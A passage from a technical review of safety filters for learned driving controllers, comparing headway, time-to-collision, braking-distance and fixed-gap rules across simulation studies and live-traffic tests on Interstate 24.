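| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The robot trained with the filter alone did worse once the filter was removed than a robot trained without one, because it had learned to rely on the filter. The penalty prevented most of this, but made almost no difference while the filter was on.

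The caged networks in Kuutti's final tests had all trained with the penalty. Kuutti and colleagues also trained a network with the cage but no penalty, but did not include it in those tests, so the good results with the cage off may be due as much to the penalty as to the cage. The drop to 38.7% was for a robot avoiding fixed obstacles, so it does not predict how badly a car in traffic would do, but the mechanism is the same.

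Researchers disagree about whether relying on the filter is a fault. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to compete against each other, treats it as desirable for the policy to "cooperate with the filter", and keeps the same filter in training and use. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the controller's reward, so that safety does not compete with the task, and lets the controller adapt to the filter's corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained this way can eventually perform as well under the filter as one trained to account for the safety constraints. The proof applies only to the controller combined with the filter.

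For a car, a penalty seems worth having because sensors fail, and an engineer may later change the headway limit for wet roads or a new regulation, so the filter would differ from the one used in training. Frequent corrections also cause trouble when the filter works perfectly. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that they can take the car far from its intended path. For controllers that imitate recorded driving, it proposes alternating ordinary training with steps that move the network's commands towards the filtered ones.

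Cheng and colleagues dealt with the same problem in 2019 by changing what the learning algorithm updates. If a network's command would cause a collision with an obstacle and the filter steers round it, the next version of the controller should start from the corrected steering. They therefore trained a second network to reproduce the filter's past corrections and added its output to the controller's command. In their other test, balancing a pendulum, the filter no longer needed to make corrections by the end of training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) found a similar decline with a drifting car, whose filter made large corrections early in training and smaller ones later.

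A learned controller may still need corrections from a safety check after long training. Nageshrao, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Robust AI Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a controller at Ford on a simulated three-lane motorway. When a command failed the safety check, the car carried out a safe one instead, but the system recorded the failed command as a collision so that the controller could learn from it. Without the check, training always ended in collision. When they kept retraining the controller in use, the number of corrections fell steadily over 30,000 drives but never reached zero. They suggest that the network's approximations still produce occasional unsafe choices, and that the check's fixed rules may reject some commands unnecessarily.

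A penalty also trains the controller to avoid the minimum headway. In Kuutti's experiment this did no harm, because the reward already favoured 2 s and the cage began to intervene at 1.6 s. If the limit were 2 s and the controller had learned to follow at 1.5 s to keep up with traffic, the penalty would push it to leave longer gaps everywhere, including where the shorter gap was physically safe. The limit would then affect its driving even when the cage never intervened.

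### What one simulated leader cannot show

Ten hours without a crash is too short a test to show that either larger network is safe enough for a road. By the usual statistical rule, no crashes in ten hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to three crashes in ten hours, or one every 350 km at the average speed in Kuutti's tests. The test is long enough to distinguish a network that always crashes from one that rarely does.

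The test also left out stationary queues, where a two-second headway limit is weakest because it would require impossible braking. The lead vehicle in Kuutti's ordinary tests never drove slower than 17 m/s, and the speed difference between it and the larger networks never exceeded 11 m/s, just under the 12 m/s that a two-second limit can handle with braking of 6 m/s². On a dry road, these drives therefore stayed within the range where a headway limit works well.

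With no vehicle behind the ego vehicle, unnecessary braking reduces the reward only a little. Cheng's line of cars did include a follower, and *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (2023) used a similar line in which the fourth car had to keep 9–10 m behind the third. When its requirements conflicted, the fourth car could end up too close to the fifth, which a cage that can only add braking cannot correct.

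Neither Kuutti nor Cheng compared a headway limit with a braking-distance margin. Kuutti and colleagues took their thresholds from earlier work that aimed to prevent collisions with few unnecessary interventions, and tested no others. Their results support having some limit during training, but do not show that 1.6 s is better than 1.2 s or 2 s, or that headway is the right quantity to limit.

Simulations with a single leader also leave out cut-ins. In the earlier cut-in example, with a headway of 0.4 s, Kuutti's cage would require full braking whatever the other car's speed, even with traffic behind. The barrier filter lets the ego vehicle hold its speed if the other car is pulling away at 35 m/s. The cage would also penalise the network for a breach that another driver caused, which could teach the network to follow closely so that nobody can move in.

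## Simulations with several lanes

When a learned controller may change lanes, its safety filter must restrict lane changes as well as limit how fast the car approaches its leader. Recent simulation studies mostly use a filter that measures the gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane, and forbids the lane change if either gap is too short. Some researchers define "too short" by time headway, and others by time to collision, a braking distance or a fixed number of metres.

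With a single leader, an overcautious filter only slows the car down, but with several lanes it can also keep the car from joining a motorway or taking its exit. A collision count is therefore hard to interpret without the share of completed manoeuvres.

### Headway in both lanes

The filter most like the single-lane headway barrier has a headway limit of only 0.5 s. Hegde and Bouroche (2025), in *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields*, tested it on cars joining a motorway from a slip road. They used an extended version of highway-env, a simple simulator that is common in this field. The road carries two to six cars in light traffic and four to eight in moderate traffic. All the cars are automated, run the same filter and exchange their positions and speeds by radio without delay or loss. A controller trained by reinforcement learning decides when each car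 changes lanes.

The barrier function for the leader is h = gap − 0.5·v, with a small buffer in case the car speeds up during the next time step. h may shrink by at most 3.25% per step, which at 15 steps a second is almost the same as k = 0.5 per second in the earlier formula. The car may change lanes only if the same condition holds for the vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane. The filter calculates the required rear gap from the rear car's speed, since that car will be the follower. It repeats the check during the manoeuvre and steers the car back if a gap becomes too short.

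In 100 test runs, the controller without the filter crashed 6.3 times on average in light traffic and 5 times in moderate traffic. With the filter it never crashed. The filter raised the average speed from 27.7 to 28.4 m/s in light traffic and lowered it by about 3%, from 27.3 to 26.5 m/s, in moderate traffic. The filter stayed on during these tests, whereas Kuutti and colleagues switched their safety cage off for their final tests, so this result is direct evidence that an active headway limit prevents collisions.

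It is not evidence for a two-second limit, though. At 28 m/s, a 5 m car that keeps 0.5 s at both ends needs 33 m of road, while one that keeps two seconds needs 117 m. The cars start 50 m apart, so at that speed they would breach a two-second limit from the beginning. Hegde and Bouroche also left out traffic of more than eight cars because it might not offer enough chances for a safe lane change. A headway rule would probably hinder the cars most in that traffic.

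The short limit also depends on the cars being alike. In the earlier example with unequal brakes, the follower needed 1.1 s at 30 m/s.

Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, used headway in two separate roles. Their ego vehicle is a 44-tonne tractor-trailer with a top speed of 25 m/s on a three-lane motorway in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The learned controller chooses a speed, a lane and a following headway of 1, 2 or 3 s, and conventional code carries out the choice. For following, headway is therefore a target. The filter acts only on lane changes, for which it requires

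gap = s₀ + T·v + v·Δv/(2√(a·b))

where v is the follower's speed, Δv the closing speed, s₀ a standstill distance, T a headway, a the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable braking rate. The formula comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard model of how drivers follow one another.

The truck moves sideways at 0.8 m/s, so it crosses a 3.2 m lane in 4 s. If it is 2.5 m wide, it enters the new lane after 0.4 s and has fully left the old one after 3.6 s. The filter predicts the gaps at these moments. The old leader must stay far enough ahead until the truck has left the old lane, and the new leader must be far enough ahead both when the truck enters the new lane and when the manoeuvre ends. The vehicle behind must be far enough back when the truck enters. Green asked when the vehicle in the new lane starts to count. Here the new leader counts from the moment the truck enters the new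 lane, and the old leader also counts for about three more seconds.

The closing-speed term depends on the truck's maximum acceleration, which is only 0.1 m/s², so it behaves very differently from the braking distance it resembles. When the truck is travelling at 25 m/s behind a vehicle at 20 m/s, the term adds 81 m if b is the truck's full braking of 6 m/s², and more if b is gentler. Braking away the 5 m/s difference at 6 m/s² takes only about 2 m. The truck must therefore pull out very early to overtake, which suits a heavy vehicle but has little to do with avoiding a crash.

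The rear gap, however, may be shorter than it seems. All distances are measured from front bumper to front bumper, so the gap behind the truck includes the truck's own length. If the truck is as long as Green's tractor-trailer (18.3 m), a follower at 25 m/s has 0.7 s less headway than the measured distance implies, unless the standstill distance allows for the truck's length.

Pathare and colleagues trained the controller to trade off safety, driver time and energy, and compared many versions with different priorities. Without the filter, fewer versions drove without a collision, and those that usually reached their destination cost more to run. With the filter, the best versions cost 0.0012 euros per metre on an empty road, which matches the calculated optimum, and the same in medium and dense traffic. The filter doesn't seem to make driving more expensive. The safety evidence is weaker,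 because each version drove only five 3 km runs at each traffic level and the comparison leaves out every version that collided.

### Time to collision for entering a lane

A time-to-collision rule requires no gap between vehicles travelling at the same speed, so it suits platoons, which are lines of connected cars that follow one another more closely than a headway rule would allow.

Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, simulated a two-lane motorway in SUMO. Only platoons use the inner lane, while the outer lane carries equal numbers of connected automated and human-driven cars. The learned controller must move a car from the outer lane to the rear of a chosen platoon. The filter forbids the lane change if the time to collision is below 2 s with either the last car of the platoon or the leader of the next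 platoon behind. While the car is in the outer lane, the filter also forbids speed changes if the time to collision with the vehicle ahead or behind is below 1 s.

The simulations tested the filter with three learning algorithms in four traffic mixes, each with 2,000 vehicles an hour in the platoon lane. The collision rate was 0.0% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 0.1% in the other, but the cars abandoned between 2.8% and 8.3% of their attempts to join. Some of these attempts would have succeeded without the filter, though with less than 2 s to spare.

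The alternative was to put the same thresholds into the reward as penalties and drive without a filter. With the best algorithm, this worked about as well as the filter. More than 97.5% of attempts succeeded, compared with 94.4–96.9% with the filter, and fewer than 1% ended in a collision. With the other two algorithms, success rates in this heavy traffic fell below 90% with the penalties but were 91.6–97.1% with the filter. As in the experiments with a single leader, a filter helps most when the controller has not learned well.

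A two-second headway limit would make these manoeuvres impossible. The reward favours joining 10–20 m behind the platoon, a headway of 0.4–0.7 s at 100 km/h. The car then closes up to about 5 m, or less than 0.2 s. The time-to-collision filter allows this because the speeds match. If the platoon brakes hard, the joining car relies on radio messages from the car ahead to brake in time.

In *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*, Mu, Zhang and Park (2026) also wanted connected cars to form platoons, but without a reserved lane. They wrote their own simulator of a three-lane road with 24 vehicles travelling at about 20 m/s. The simulated human drivers are cautious, normal or aggressive. A connected car may change lanes only if its time to collision with vehicles in the target lane exceeds 2.5 s. A central coordinator also stops two connected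 cars from taking the same gap at the same moment. Cruise control handles following separately, with a target headway of 1.0 s behind a connected car and 1.5 s behind a human driver.

The 2.5 s threshold still allows the ego vehicle, travelling at 20 m/s, to pull in 5 m ahead of a driver at 22 m/s, which leaves that driver a headway of only 0.2 s. Only that driver can then restore the gap, although the cruise control can later restore the ego vehicle's own following distance.

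The learned controllers had no collisions at any of three shares of connected cars, with 100 runs of 80 s at each share. For comparison, Mu and colleagues let MOBIL, a widely used rule-based model of lane changing, control the connected cars, and collisions occurred in up to 2% of runs. These were sideways collisions during lane changes and merges, not rear-end collisions.

MOBIL has its own safety check, which in this study allowed a lane change only if the vehicle behind would not have to brake harder than a gentle 0.8 m/s². MOBIL also followed other cars almost as safely as the main learned controller did. With half the cars connected, the average shortest time to collision with a leader in the same lane was 4.3 s for MOBIL and 4.6 s for the learned controller. A filter or test that checks only the leader would therefore have missed the danger, because a car alongside that is heading for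 the same space is not yet a leader.

The coordinator is meant to solve this problem, but it needs radio contact and cannot stop a human driver from taking the gap. The study also does not show how many collisions the coordinator prevented and how many the time-to-collision rule prevented. The difference from MOBIL is uncertain, since no collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The learned controller drove at most 0.1 m/s slower than MOBIL, a negligible difference. With half the cars connected, it kept 89% of them in platoons, compared with 70% for MOBIL.

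### Braking distance and drivers who force their way in

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies a braking-distance rule to every neighbouring vehicle. In the CARLA simulator, its filter checks the gaps ahead of and behind the car, both in its lane and in the lane next to it. These four checks determine which of four actions the car may take: speed up, hold its speed, slow down or change lanes. If the filter rejects the controller's first choice, a second network chooses among the remaining actions, and a third takes over if necessary.

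In ordinary traffic on a three-lane road, the car had no collisions in 1,000 runs at an average speed of 7.3 m/s. The runs lasted up to 40 s each and covered about 290 km in all, so the true rate could still be as high as one collision per 100 km.

Although the title refers to highways, the ego vehicle never exceeds 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the surrounding traffic starts at 5–6 m/s. At 10 m/s behind a vehicle at 5 m/s, with braking of 6 m/s² for both, the required gap is about 6 m plus the distance covered during the reaction time. At 30 m/s behind a stationary queue, it is 75 m plus the reaction distance. The study therefore doesn't test the rule where it differs most from a headway limit.

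The tests on slip roads show why completed manoeuvres matter, because three controllers avoided collisions about equally often but took the exit at very different rates. The car merged successfully in 90% of runs and took its exit in 80%, with no collisions in either task. Yan and colleagues compared it with a controller that hands over to the Intelligent Driver Model whenever its own action is unsafe. That car avoided collisions in 97.8% of the exit runs but took the exit in only 0.1%. A simpler filter, which picks the controller's next-best safe action, avoided collisions in 99.7% and took the exit in 42%.

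In a second set of tests, vehicles in the next lane could suddenly cut in when they were close to the ego vehicle. On the three-lane road, the collision rate rose from zero to 13.4%, roughly one collision every 2 km, while the average speed fell only to 6.7 m/s. On the two-lane road, the collision rate was 7.1% with the filter, compared with 61% without the layer that replaces unsafe actions. Collisions still occurred because a car that moves over from alongside leaves no gap, and a following-distance rule cannot restore one in time.

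Part of the rule may even increase the risk of a collision. If the vehicle behind is too close, the filter forbids the ego vehicle to slow down. If the gap ahead is also too short and the next lane is not free, the only permitted action is to hold the current speed, so a tailgater can prevent the ego vehicle from braking for its leader. At 10 m/s behind a leader at 5 m/s, a gap of 8 m would close in 1.6 s. Kuutti's cage would brake regardless of the vehicle behind, which is better here because gentle braking is safer for both cars than running into the leader. Yan and colleagues do not say how many of the collisions happened this way.

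Safeguards that assume the worst about other drivers can also fail, either by colliding or by missing lane changes. In a 2020 comparison of two safeguards that could brake and change lanes, the worst-case one had 66 collisions and 687 hard brakes, while the adaptive one had 43 collisions and 28 hard brakes. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff built a lane-change filter in 2020 that predicts every position other vehicles could reach. According to Yin and colleagues, it avoided collisions but achieved only 75–88% of its lane-change goals. The filter built by Yin's group had a higher success rate, but on a different task and with much weaker assumptions about other drivers.

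A filter can also gain time by reacting earlier to a cut-in. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has to move 0.95 m before its side reaches the line, which takes about a second at a sideways speed of 1 m/s. In the earlier example, an ego vehicle at 30 m/s that started to react when the other car reached the line could not avoid hitting it, because the car entered 12 m ahead at 20 m/s. If the ego vehicle reacts as soon as the other car begins to move over, the gap is still 21.5 m. The ego vehicle needs 13.3 m, so it avoids the collision with 8 m to spare.

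Yan and colleagues count a vehicle as being in both lanes once one of its corners is within 0.5 m of the line between them. This helps more than any plausible change in the headway limit would, but it also causes false alarms. Their cars are 2 m wide and their lanes 3.5 m, so a car counts as being in both lanes once it drifts 25 cm from the middle of its own. Many human drivers drift that far without intending to change lanes.

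### A fixed distance with a long view

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) enforced a fixed 20 m gap on a two- or three-lane road in highway-env, where the ego vehicle drives at 20–29 m/s. The headway therefore falls from 1.0 s at the lowest speed to 0.69 s at the highest, leaving less time to react as the car speeds up. The two-second rule was meant to correct this fault. At 29 m/s, 20 m is enough behind a leader at the same speed with equally good brakes if the ego vehicle reacts in half a second. With the unequal brakes of the earlier example, it would need 32 m.

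The distance is simple, but the filter uses it in a more sophisticated way. Before the car drives, a program uses a simplified model of the road to find every situation that could follow from each action. It forbids any action after which the car could no longer be guaranteed to keep 20 m. The filter can therefore prevent the car from getting boxed in. On the three-lane road, for example, it makes a car in the middle lane move left while there is still room to overtake the vehicle ahead. A headway barrier uses only the present gap and speeds, so it would not act until the car was already boxed in.

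The guarantee holds only if the other vehicles behave as they do in the deterministic model, so it does not cover an unexpected cut-in. The method also becomes unwieldy as the road gets more complicated. When the ego vehicle can change its speed, the filter is a table of 3,553 entries for two lanes and 232,216 for three. Rieder and colleagues mainly wanted to make such tables understandable, and for the larger one they built a decision tree that a person can use to judge how dangerous the current situation is. The tree has 57 nodes, counting both questions and end points, and a person follows only one path through it. A headway limit needs no such explanation, which is an advantage for engineers and regulators who have to check it.

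### How the rules compare

The table compares the rules for a follower at 30 m/s behind a vehicle at the same speed or slower. The ego vehicle can be either one, since the rules for lane changes also cover the gap behind the ego vehicle. The braking-distance row assumes a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s² for both vehicles. The truck filter is omitted because its result depends heavily on the truck's weak acceleration.

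| Rule | Same speed | 5 m/s slower | 10 m/s slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headway of 0.5 s | 15 m | 15 m | 15 m |
| Time to collision of 2 s | none | 10 m | 20 m |
| Time to collision of 2.5 s | none | 13 m | 25 m |
| Fixed distance | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| Braking distance | 15 m | 38 m | 57 m |
| *Headway of 2 s, for comparison* | *60 m* | *60 m* | *60 m* |

How the five rules rank in strictness depends on the speed difference. At equal speeds, the fixed distance is the strictest and the time-to-collision rule requires no gap. When the vehicle ahead is 10 m/s slower, the braking distance is by far the strictest and the half-second headway the most lenient. None of the five requires close to 60 m at equal speeds. The researchers chose thresholds that leave room for lane changes in their simulated traffic, where a two-second headway would often leave none.

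Two of the six studies use headway as the rule for lane changes, two use time to collision, one uses braking distance, and one uses a fixed distance. Headway is also the usual target for ordinary following, even where another rule decides when the car may enter a lane. Mu and colleagues make this division most clearly. It is sensible because headway works well in steady following, where speeds are similar, but a car that changes lanes often meets traffic at a different speed.

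The collision rates cannot show which rule is best, because the studies differ in almost everything else.

| Study | Ego vehicle's speed | Other vehicles | Collisions with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegde and Bouroche | about 27–28 m/s on average | all connected, with the same filter | none in 100 runs |
| Yin and colleagues | motorway speeds | platoons in one lane, half human drivers in the other | 0.0–0.1% of attempts |
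| Mu and colleagues | about 20 m/s | at least half human drivers, with simulated driving styles | none in 100 runs per setting |
| Yan and colleagues, ordinary traffic | up to 10 m/s | simulated drivers of three styles | none in 1,000 runs |
| Yan and colleagues, forced lane changes | up to 10 m/s | the same, but some force their way in | 13.4% of runs |

The last two rows have the same road and braking-distance rule, yet the collision rate rises from zero to 13.4% when the simulated drivers behave differently. This difference is much larger than any between the rules in ordinary traffic. A headway filter that had no collisions among cooperative cars might do as badly or worse against drivers who force their way in. To rank the rules, researchers would have to run one controller under each of them, with the same traffic and cut-ins. They would also have to set the thresholds so that each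 rule reduces speed and causes abandoned manoeuvres to the same extent. Otherwise, the rule with the strictest threshold could rank first, regardless of which quantity it limits.

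## Road tests in live traffic

A car with a two-second headway filter has driven through ordinary traffic in Nashville without hitting anything, but its headway sometimes fell below two seconds. This happened when other drivers cut in, but the car also sometimes came closer than the proof allows to a leader it had followed safely from the start. How much this matters depends on whether the filter is meant to maintain the headway, restore it or prevent a crash.

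### A filter around a blind cruise controller

Gunter and colleagues deliberately chose a controller that needed a filter. Their cruise control held the driver's chosen speed and ignored other vehicles, so on its own it would have run into any slower car ahead. The filter had the settings described earlier, a two-second minimum and k = 0.1 per second, and took the gap and closing speed from the Toyota RAV4's own radar. A small onboard computer intercepted the factory cruise control's acceleration commands and replaced them with the filtered ones.

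The team drove in December 2021 and January 2022, mostly on motorways, with a trained driver ready to take over. They recorded 1.9 hours of driving under automatic control and divided it into 106 episodes, in each of which the car followed one vehicle. An episode began when a vehicle moved in ahead or came within the radar's range of 250 m. It ended when that vehicle left or another one cut in.

In 55 episodes, about one every two minutes, the headway was already too short at the start, usually because another vehicle had cut in. The filter controls only its own car, so it cannot prevent this, but the headway recovered each time. The filter braked when a slower vehicle cut in and stayed inactive when a faster one did, in which case the gap opened by itself.

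The other 51 episodes began with a long enough headway, so in theory it should never have fallen below two seconds, but it fell as low as 1.17 s. The largest shortfall in distance was 8.7 m. These figures also cover driving after the car had recovered from a cut-in.

The car must have been travelling at 10.5 m/s (38 km/h) or less when its headway was shortest, at 1.17 s. That headway is 0.83 s too short, which at 10.5 m/s is 8.7 m, the largest shortfall recorded. At any higher speed, the shortfall would have exceeded that maximum. At 30 m/s, a shortfall of 8.7 m would still leave a headway of 1.7 s.

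In the earlier example with unequal brakes, a follower at its leader's speed needs a headway of about 0.7 s at 10.5 m/s and 1.1 s at 30 m/s. The car therefore broke its two-second limit but probably still had room to brake, unless the leader was much slower. The same radar supplied both the filter and the record, so if it misjudged the gap, the filter acted on the wrong distance and the recorded headway was wrong too.

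### Why the headway fell short

The filter's formula assumes that the car accelerates exactly as commanded, without delay. Gunter and colleagues think the shortfalls probably came from errors and delays in the sensors and in the car's response, and from disturbances such as changes in gradient. Their software alone could add a delay of up to 0.1 s.

The barrier formula gives an idea of how large these effects can be. Suppose the car's acceleration lags behind the command by a time τ. While the car brakes at a rate b, the shortfall grows to roughly

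T·τ·b

With T = 2 s, a lag of 0.5 s and braking of 3 m/s², this is 3 m. Most of it disappears when the braking ends.

A persistent error can do more harm. By the earlier formula T·δ/k, where δ is the missing braking, a steady error of 0.44 m/s² would produce a shortfall of 8.7 m. A 4.4% descent that the software did not allow for would cause an error of about that size.

A better model of the car would remove some of the error. In later work described by the University of Virginia Link Lab, Gunter used the recorded data to fit a model in which acceleration lags behind the command. However, a filter based on this model requires the accelerations of other vehicles, which the car has to estimate, and this introduces new error.

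Radio contact with the vehicles ahead could supply this information. Alan, He and colleagues (2024) tested a connected truck that combined an energy-saving controller with a safety-oriented, radio-based cruise control. The truck drove safely on a test track and on a public highway. It used up to 18% less energy on the track but at most 4.3% less on the highway, so even a successful track test may be a poor guide to performance in traffic.

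### Keeping the headway, restoring it and avoiding a crash

Gunter, Nice and colleagues (2025), in *Can control barrier functions keep automated vehicles safe in live freeway traffic?*, report on 1.17 hours of following other vehicles on a congested motorway. They measured breaches of the limit, slow recoveries and collisions separately because these are very different failures.

| | First test | 2025 test |
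|---|---|---|
| Driving recorded | 1.9 hours, mostly motorway | 1.17 hours, congested motorway |
| Largest shortfall after a safe start | 8.7 m | 3.4 m |
| Recovery after an unsafe start | in all 55 episodes | under way more than 98% of the time, for shortfalls over 5 m |

The car again did not always keep its headway, but 90% of the shortfalls after a safe start were under 2 m. The team suspects the car braked less than the filter commanded, which agrees with the calculation above.

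The 98% in the table is a share of time, so it does not mean that the car failed to recover from 2% of cut-ins. It covers only shortfalls of more than 5 m, where the filter requires a strong correction. If the 2025 filter also used T = 2 s and k = 0.1, a shortfall of 5 m should shrink by 0.5 m per second. Braking that is too weak by only 0.25 m/s² would cancel this, so recovery from small shortfalls is likely to be slow or interrupted.

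Recovery can also take a long time when the filter works perfectly. In the earlier example, where a car enters 12 m ahead at the same 30 m/s, the headway took 28 s to reach 1.9 s. If every unsafe start in the first test had been like this, the car would have spent nearly a quarter of its time below its minimum. The minimum works better as a distance to which the car returns, because a limit that a car breaches so often cannot mark the point at which a crash becomes likely.

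The earlier cut-in examples showed that a crash can happen even while the shortfall is shrinking. The smallest gap is therefore the most direct evidence on crashes, and in the 2025 test it was 11.7 m. Gunter and colleagues conclude that the car remained far from any collision. That conclusion is reasonable for slow traffic, but at 20 m/s the same gap would be a headway of only 0.6 s.

### When the filter does most of the driving

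A minimum headway can become the car's normal following distance. This happened when Nice, Gunter and colleagues tested two RAV4s in the left lane of Interstate 24 near Nashville during the morning rush hour (*A Middle Way to Traffic Enlightenment*). They used the same kind of filter but added 15 m to the two-second gap. The filter controlled the car for 59.4% of the time the system was active, acting as an ordinary adaptive cruise control would.

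The extra 15 m matters most at low speed. At 30 m/s the required gap is 75 m, a headway of 2.5 s, but at 10 m/s it is 35 m, or 3.5 s. A controller that normally follows at three seconds would keep more than the required gap at speeds above 15 m/s and less than that at lower speeds. In a traffic jam, the filter would override it almost constantly, while a plain two-second limit would not. The fixed distance preserves a gap at very low speeds, where two seconds of headway is only 4 m at 2 m/s and nothing at a standstill. If the 2025 test also used a fixed distance, that could explain why the gap never fell below 11.7 m in congestion.

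Nice and colleagues were also concerned that a car obeying the speed limit would be a slow obstacle for the traffic behind, a danger that headway to the leader does not measure. Their controller was meant to follow variable speed limits on overhead signs, but other drivers sometimes exceeded these by more than 25 mph (11 m/s). The controller therefore used the radar to estimate the speed of nearby vehicles, and could exceed the posted limit to stay within a chosen margin of that speed. Drivers using the controller found a margin of 4 m/s too slow and mostly chose 2 m/s.

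The filter had priority over this rule, so it could still slow the car below the speed of surrounding traffic. After a cut-in, a long minimum headway can therefore create the speed difference that the rest of the system is designed to avoid.

### Putting a learned controller on the road

*Experimental Deployment of a Reinforcement Learning Automated Vehicle Controller* (Gunter, Bunting and colleagues, 2025) replaced the blind cruise control with a learned controller, again supervised by a control barrier function. Whenever this filter overrides the controller, the car follows the filter's command, so the lag or gradient that caused shortfalls in the earlier tests causes the same error here. The learned controller can, however, change how often the filter has to act. If it slows down early, it needs less correction, but if it leaves long gaps, more drivers may cut in.

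*From Sim to Real* (Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier learned controller with a different kind of safety layer. The controller was a neural network trained to smooth out stop-and-go traffic, and it was tested on four RAV4s on Interstate 24. In training, the network lost reward if its headway fell below 1 s, or if the gap was under 7 m or over 120 m. On the road, its commands passed through a modified version of FollowerStopper, the controller discussed earlier. FollowerStopper's thresholds depend on closing speed but not on the car's own speed, so the safety layer did not enforce a time headway.

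Before driving in heavy traffic, each controller had to pass several tests. It first drove in a robotics simulator behind a leader that started and stopped abruptly. Then it controlled a real car that followed a simulated leader, so a mistake could cause only a virtual collision. Next, a passenger read the controller's chosen speeds aloud and a human driver tried to match them. Finally, the controller drove the car itself in light traffic.

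The most instructive problem occurred at long gaps. The network had learned to stay within 120 m of its leader, so by the end of training it no longer encountered longer gaps and had lost the ability to handle them. At high speed and more than 150 m behind, it slowed down and let the gap grow further. On a real road, the gap can jump to such a length when several leaders in a row change lanes. It can also appear to jump on a sharp bend, where the radar may lose the leader and report the maximum distance of 250 m.

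Lichtlé and colleagues solved this by gradually replacing the network's command with a gentle acceleration of 0.75 m/s² as the gap grew past about 120 m. This works if the leader has gone, but if the radar has only lost track of it on a bend, the car speeds up towards it. A headway filter that uses the same radar would not prevent this, because it would calculate a long and apparently safe headway.

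*A Research Testbed for Experimental Connectivity and Automation in Cars* (Nice, 2024) compared one of these drives with a simulation of it. The car mostly kept a three-second headway in both, with small differences around cut-ins. A two-second filter would seldom have intervened during steady following and would have acted mainly after other drivers cut in.

### The hundred-car trial

The largest road test of learned controllers took place on Interstate 24 from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The CIRCLES project put 100 cars into morning traffic to see whether a small share of automated vehicles could smooth stop-and-go waves. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a fleet supported by Nissan, General Motors and Toyota, with more than 150 trained drivers and two fixed routes. Almost 300 cameras along the road recorded the traffic.

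*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes two learned controllers that the team had developed. One commanded the car's acceleration directly and had two overrides, called wrappers. The other only chose the speed setting for the factory adaptive cruise control, which kept the distance to the car ahead. The trial used the second controller, so it did not test the wrappers.

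The wrappers are still a useful example of a safety envelope for a learned controller. One keeps the gap from growing too long by accelerating the car at 1.5 m/s² if the gap exceeds 120 m or six seconds of headway, whichever is longer. Without such a limit or a penalty for long gaps, the controller could save the most fuel by stopping.

The other wrapper, the failsafe, brakes at 3 m/s² when an adjusted time to collision falls to six seconds. To catch close following at equal speeds as well, it calculates with a speed for the ego vehicle that is about 13% plus 1 m/s too high. Rearranged, its minimum gap in metres is

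6 + 0.8·v + 6·(v − v_L)

This margin combines a 0.8 s headway, a fixed distance and a term for closing speed, much like the compromise suggested earlier between a headway and a braking-distance margin.

| Ego vehicle's speed | Leader's speed | Failsafe's minimum gap | Headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 14 m | 1.4 s |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 30 m | 1.0 s |
| 30 m/s | 25 m/s | 60 m | 2.0 s |
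| 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 90 m | 3.0 s |
| 30 m/s | stationary | 210 m | 7.0 s |

The failsafe allows a shorter gap than a two-second limit when both vehicles are moving at the same speed, but requires a much longer one behind a slow or stationary vehicle. It is therefore better suited to the end of a motorway queue. Even with the failsafe's gentle braking of 3 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s stops in 150 m, well within the 210 m.

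The failsafe may not prevent a collision if a leader travelling at the same speed stops suddenly. From a gap of 30 m at 30 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² prevents a collision only if the leader brakes at no more than about 3.75 m/s². The failsafe also cannot handle a dangerous cut-in. If a car enters 12 m ahead at 20 m/s, the ego vehicle closes almost 17 m while slowing to that speed, even if it brakes without delay. Jang and colleagues used this failsafe mainly to improve training in simulation, and note that cars on the road have many other failsafes.

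Cut-ins also reduced the benefit of the acceleration controller in simulation. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replayed recorded drives with 4% of the cars automated. Adding a model of lane changes based on data from Interstate 24 reduced the gain in fuel economy from 20.0% to 15.4% on the drive with the most stop-and-go traffic, and from 17.1% to 8.4% on another. The controller absorbs waves by opening a gap in front of the car, and other drivers fill that gap.

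These simulated cut-ins were relatively harmless, because the model adjusted the position of each new vehicle to keep the situation safe. They show how cut-ins affect fuel consumption, but they don't test whether the failsafe can handle a dangerous one.

In simulation, the deployed controller's benefit depended strongly on the traffic. In a stop-and-go wave, average fuel economy rose from 37.9 to at least 46.0 miles per gallon. At a bottleneck it rose only from 33.6 to 34.6, and in free-flowing traffic it did not change. *Scaling RL for Traffic Smoothing* (brainai-pro, 2025), a summary of a blog post by the Berkeley team, reports energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars in the road trial.

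The trial's result is promising for traffic, but it is only indirect evidence about an enforced headway, because a factory system designed to hold a target gap kept the distance while the network chose the speed. The trial shows that this division of work is practical on a large scale, but not that a filter could make a network safe if the network controlled the accelerator and brakes directly.

### Rare emergencies and human help

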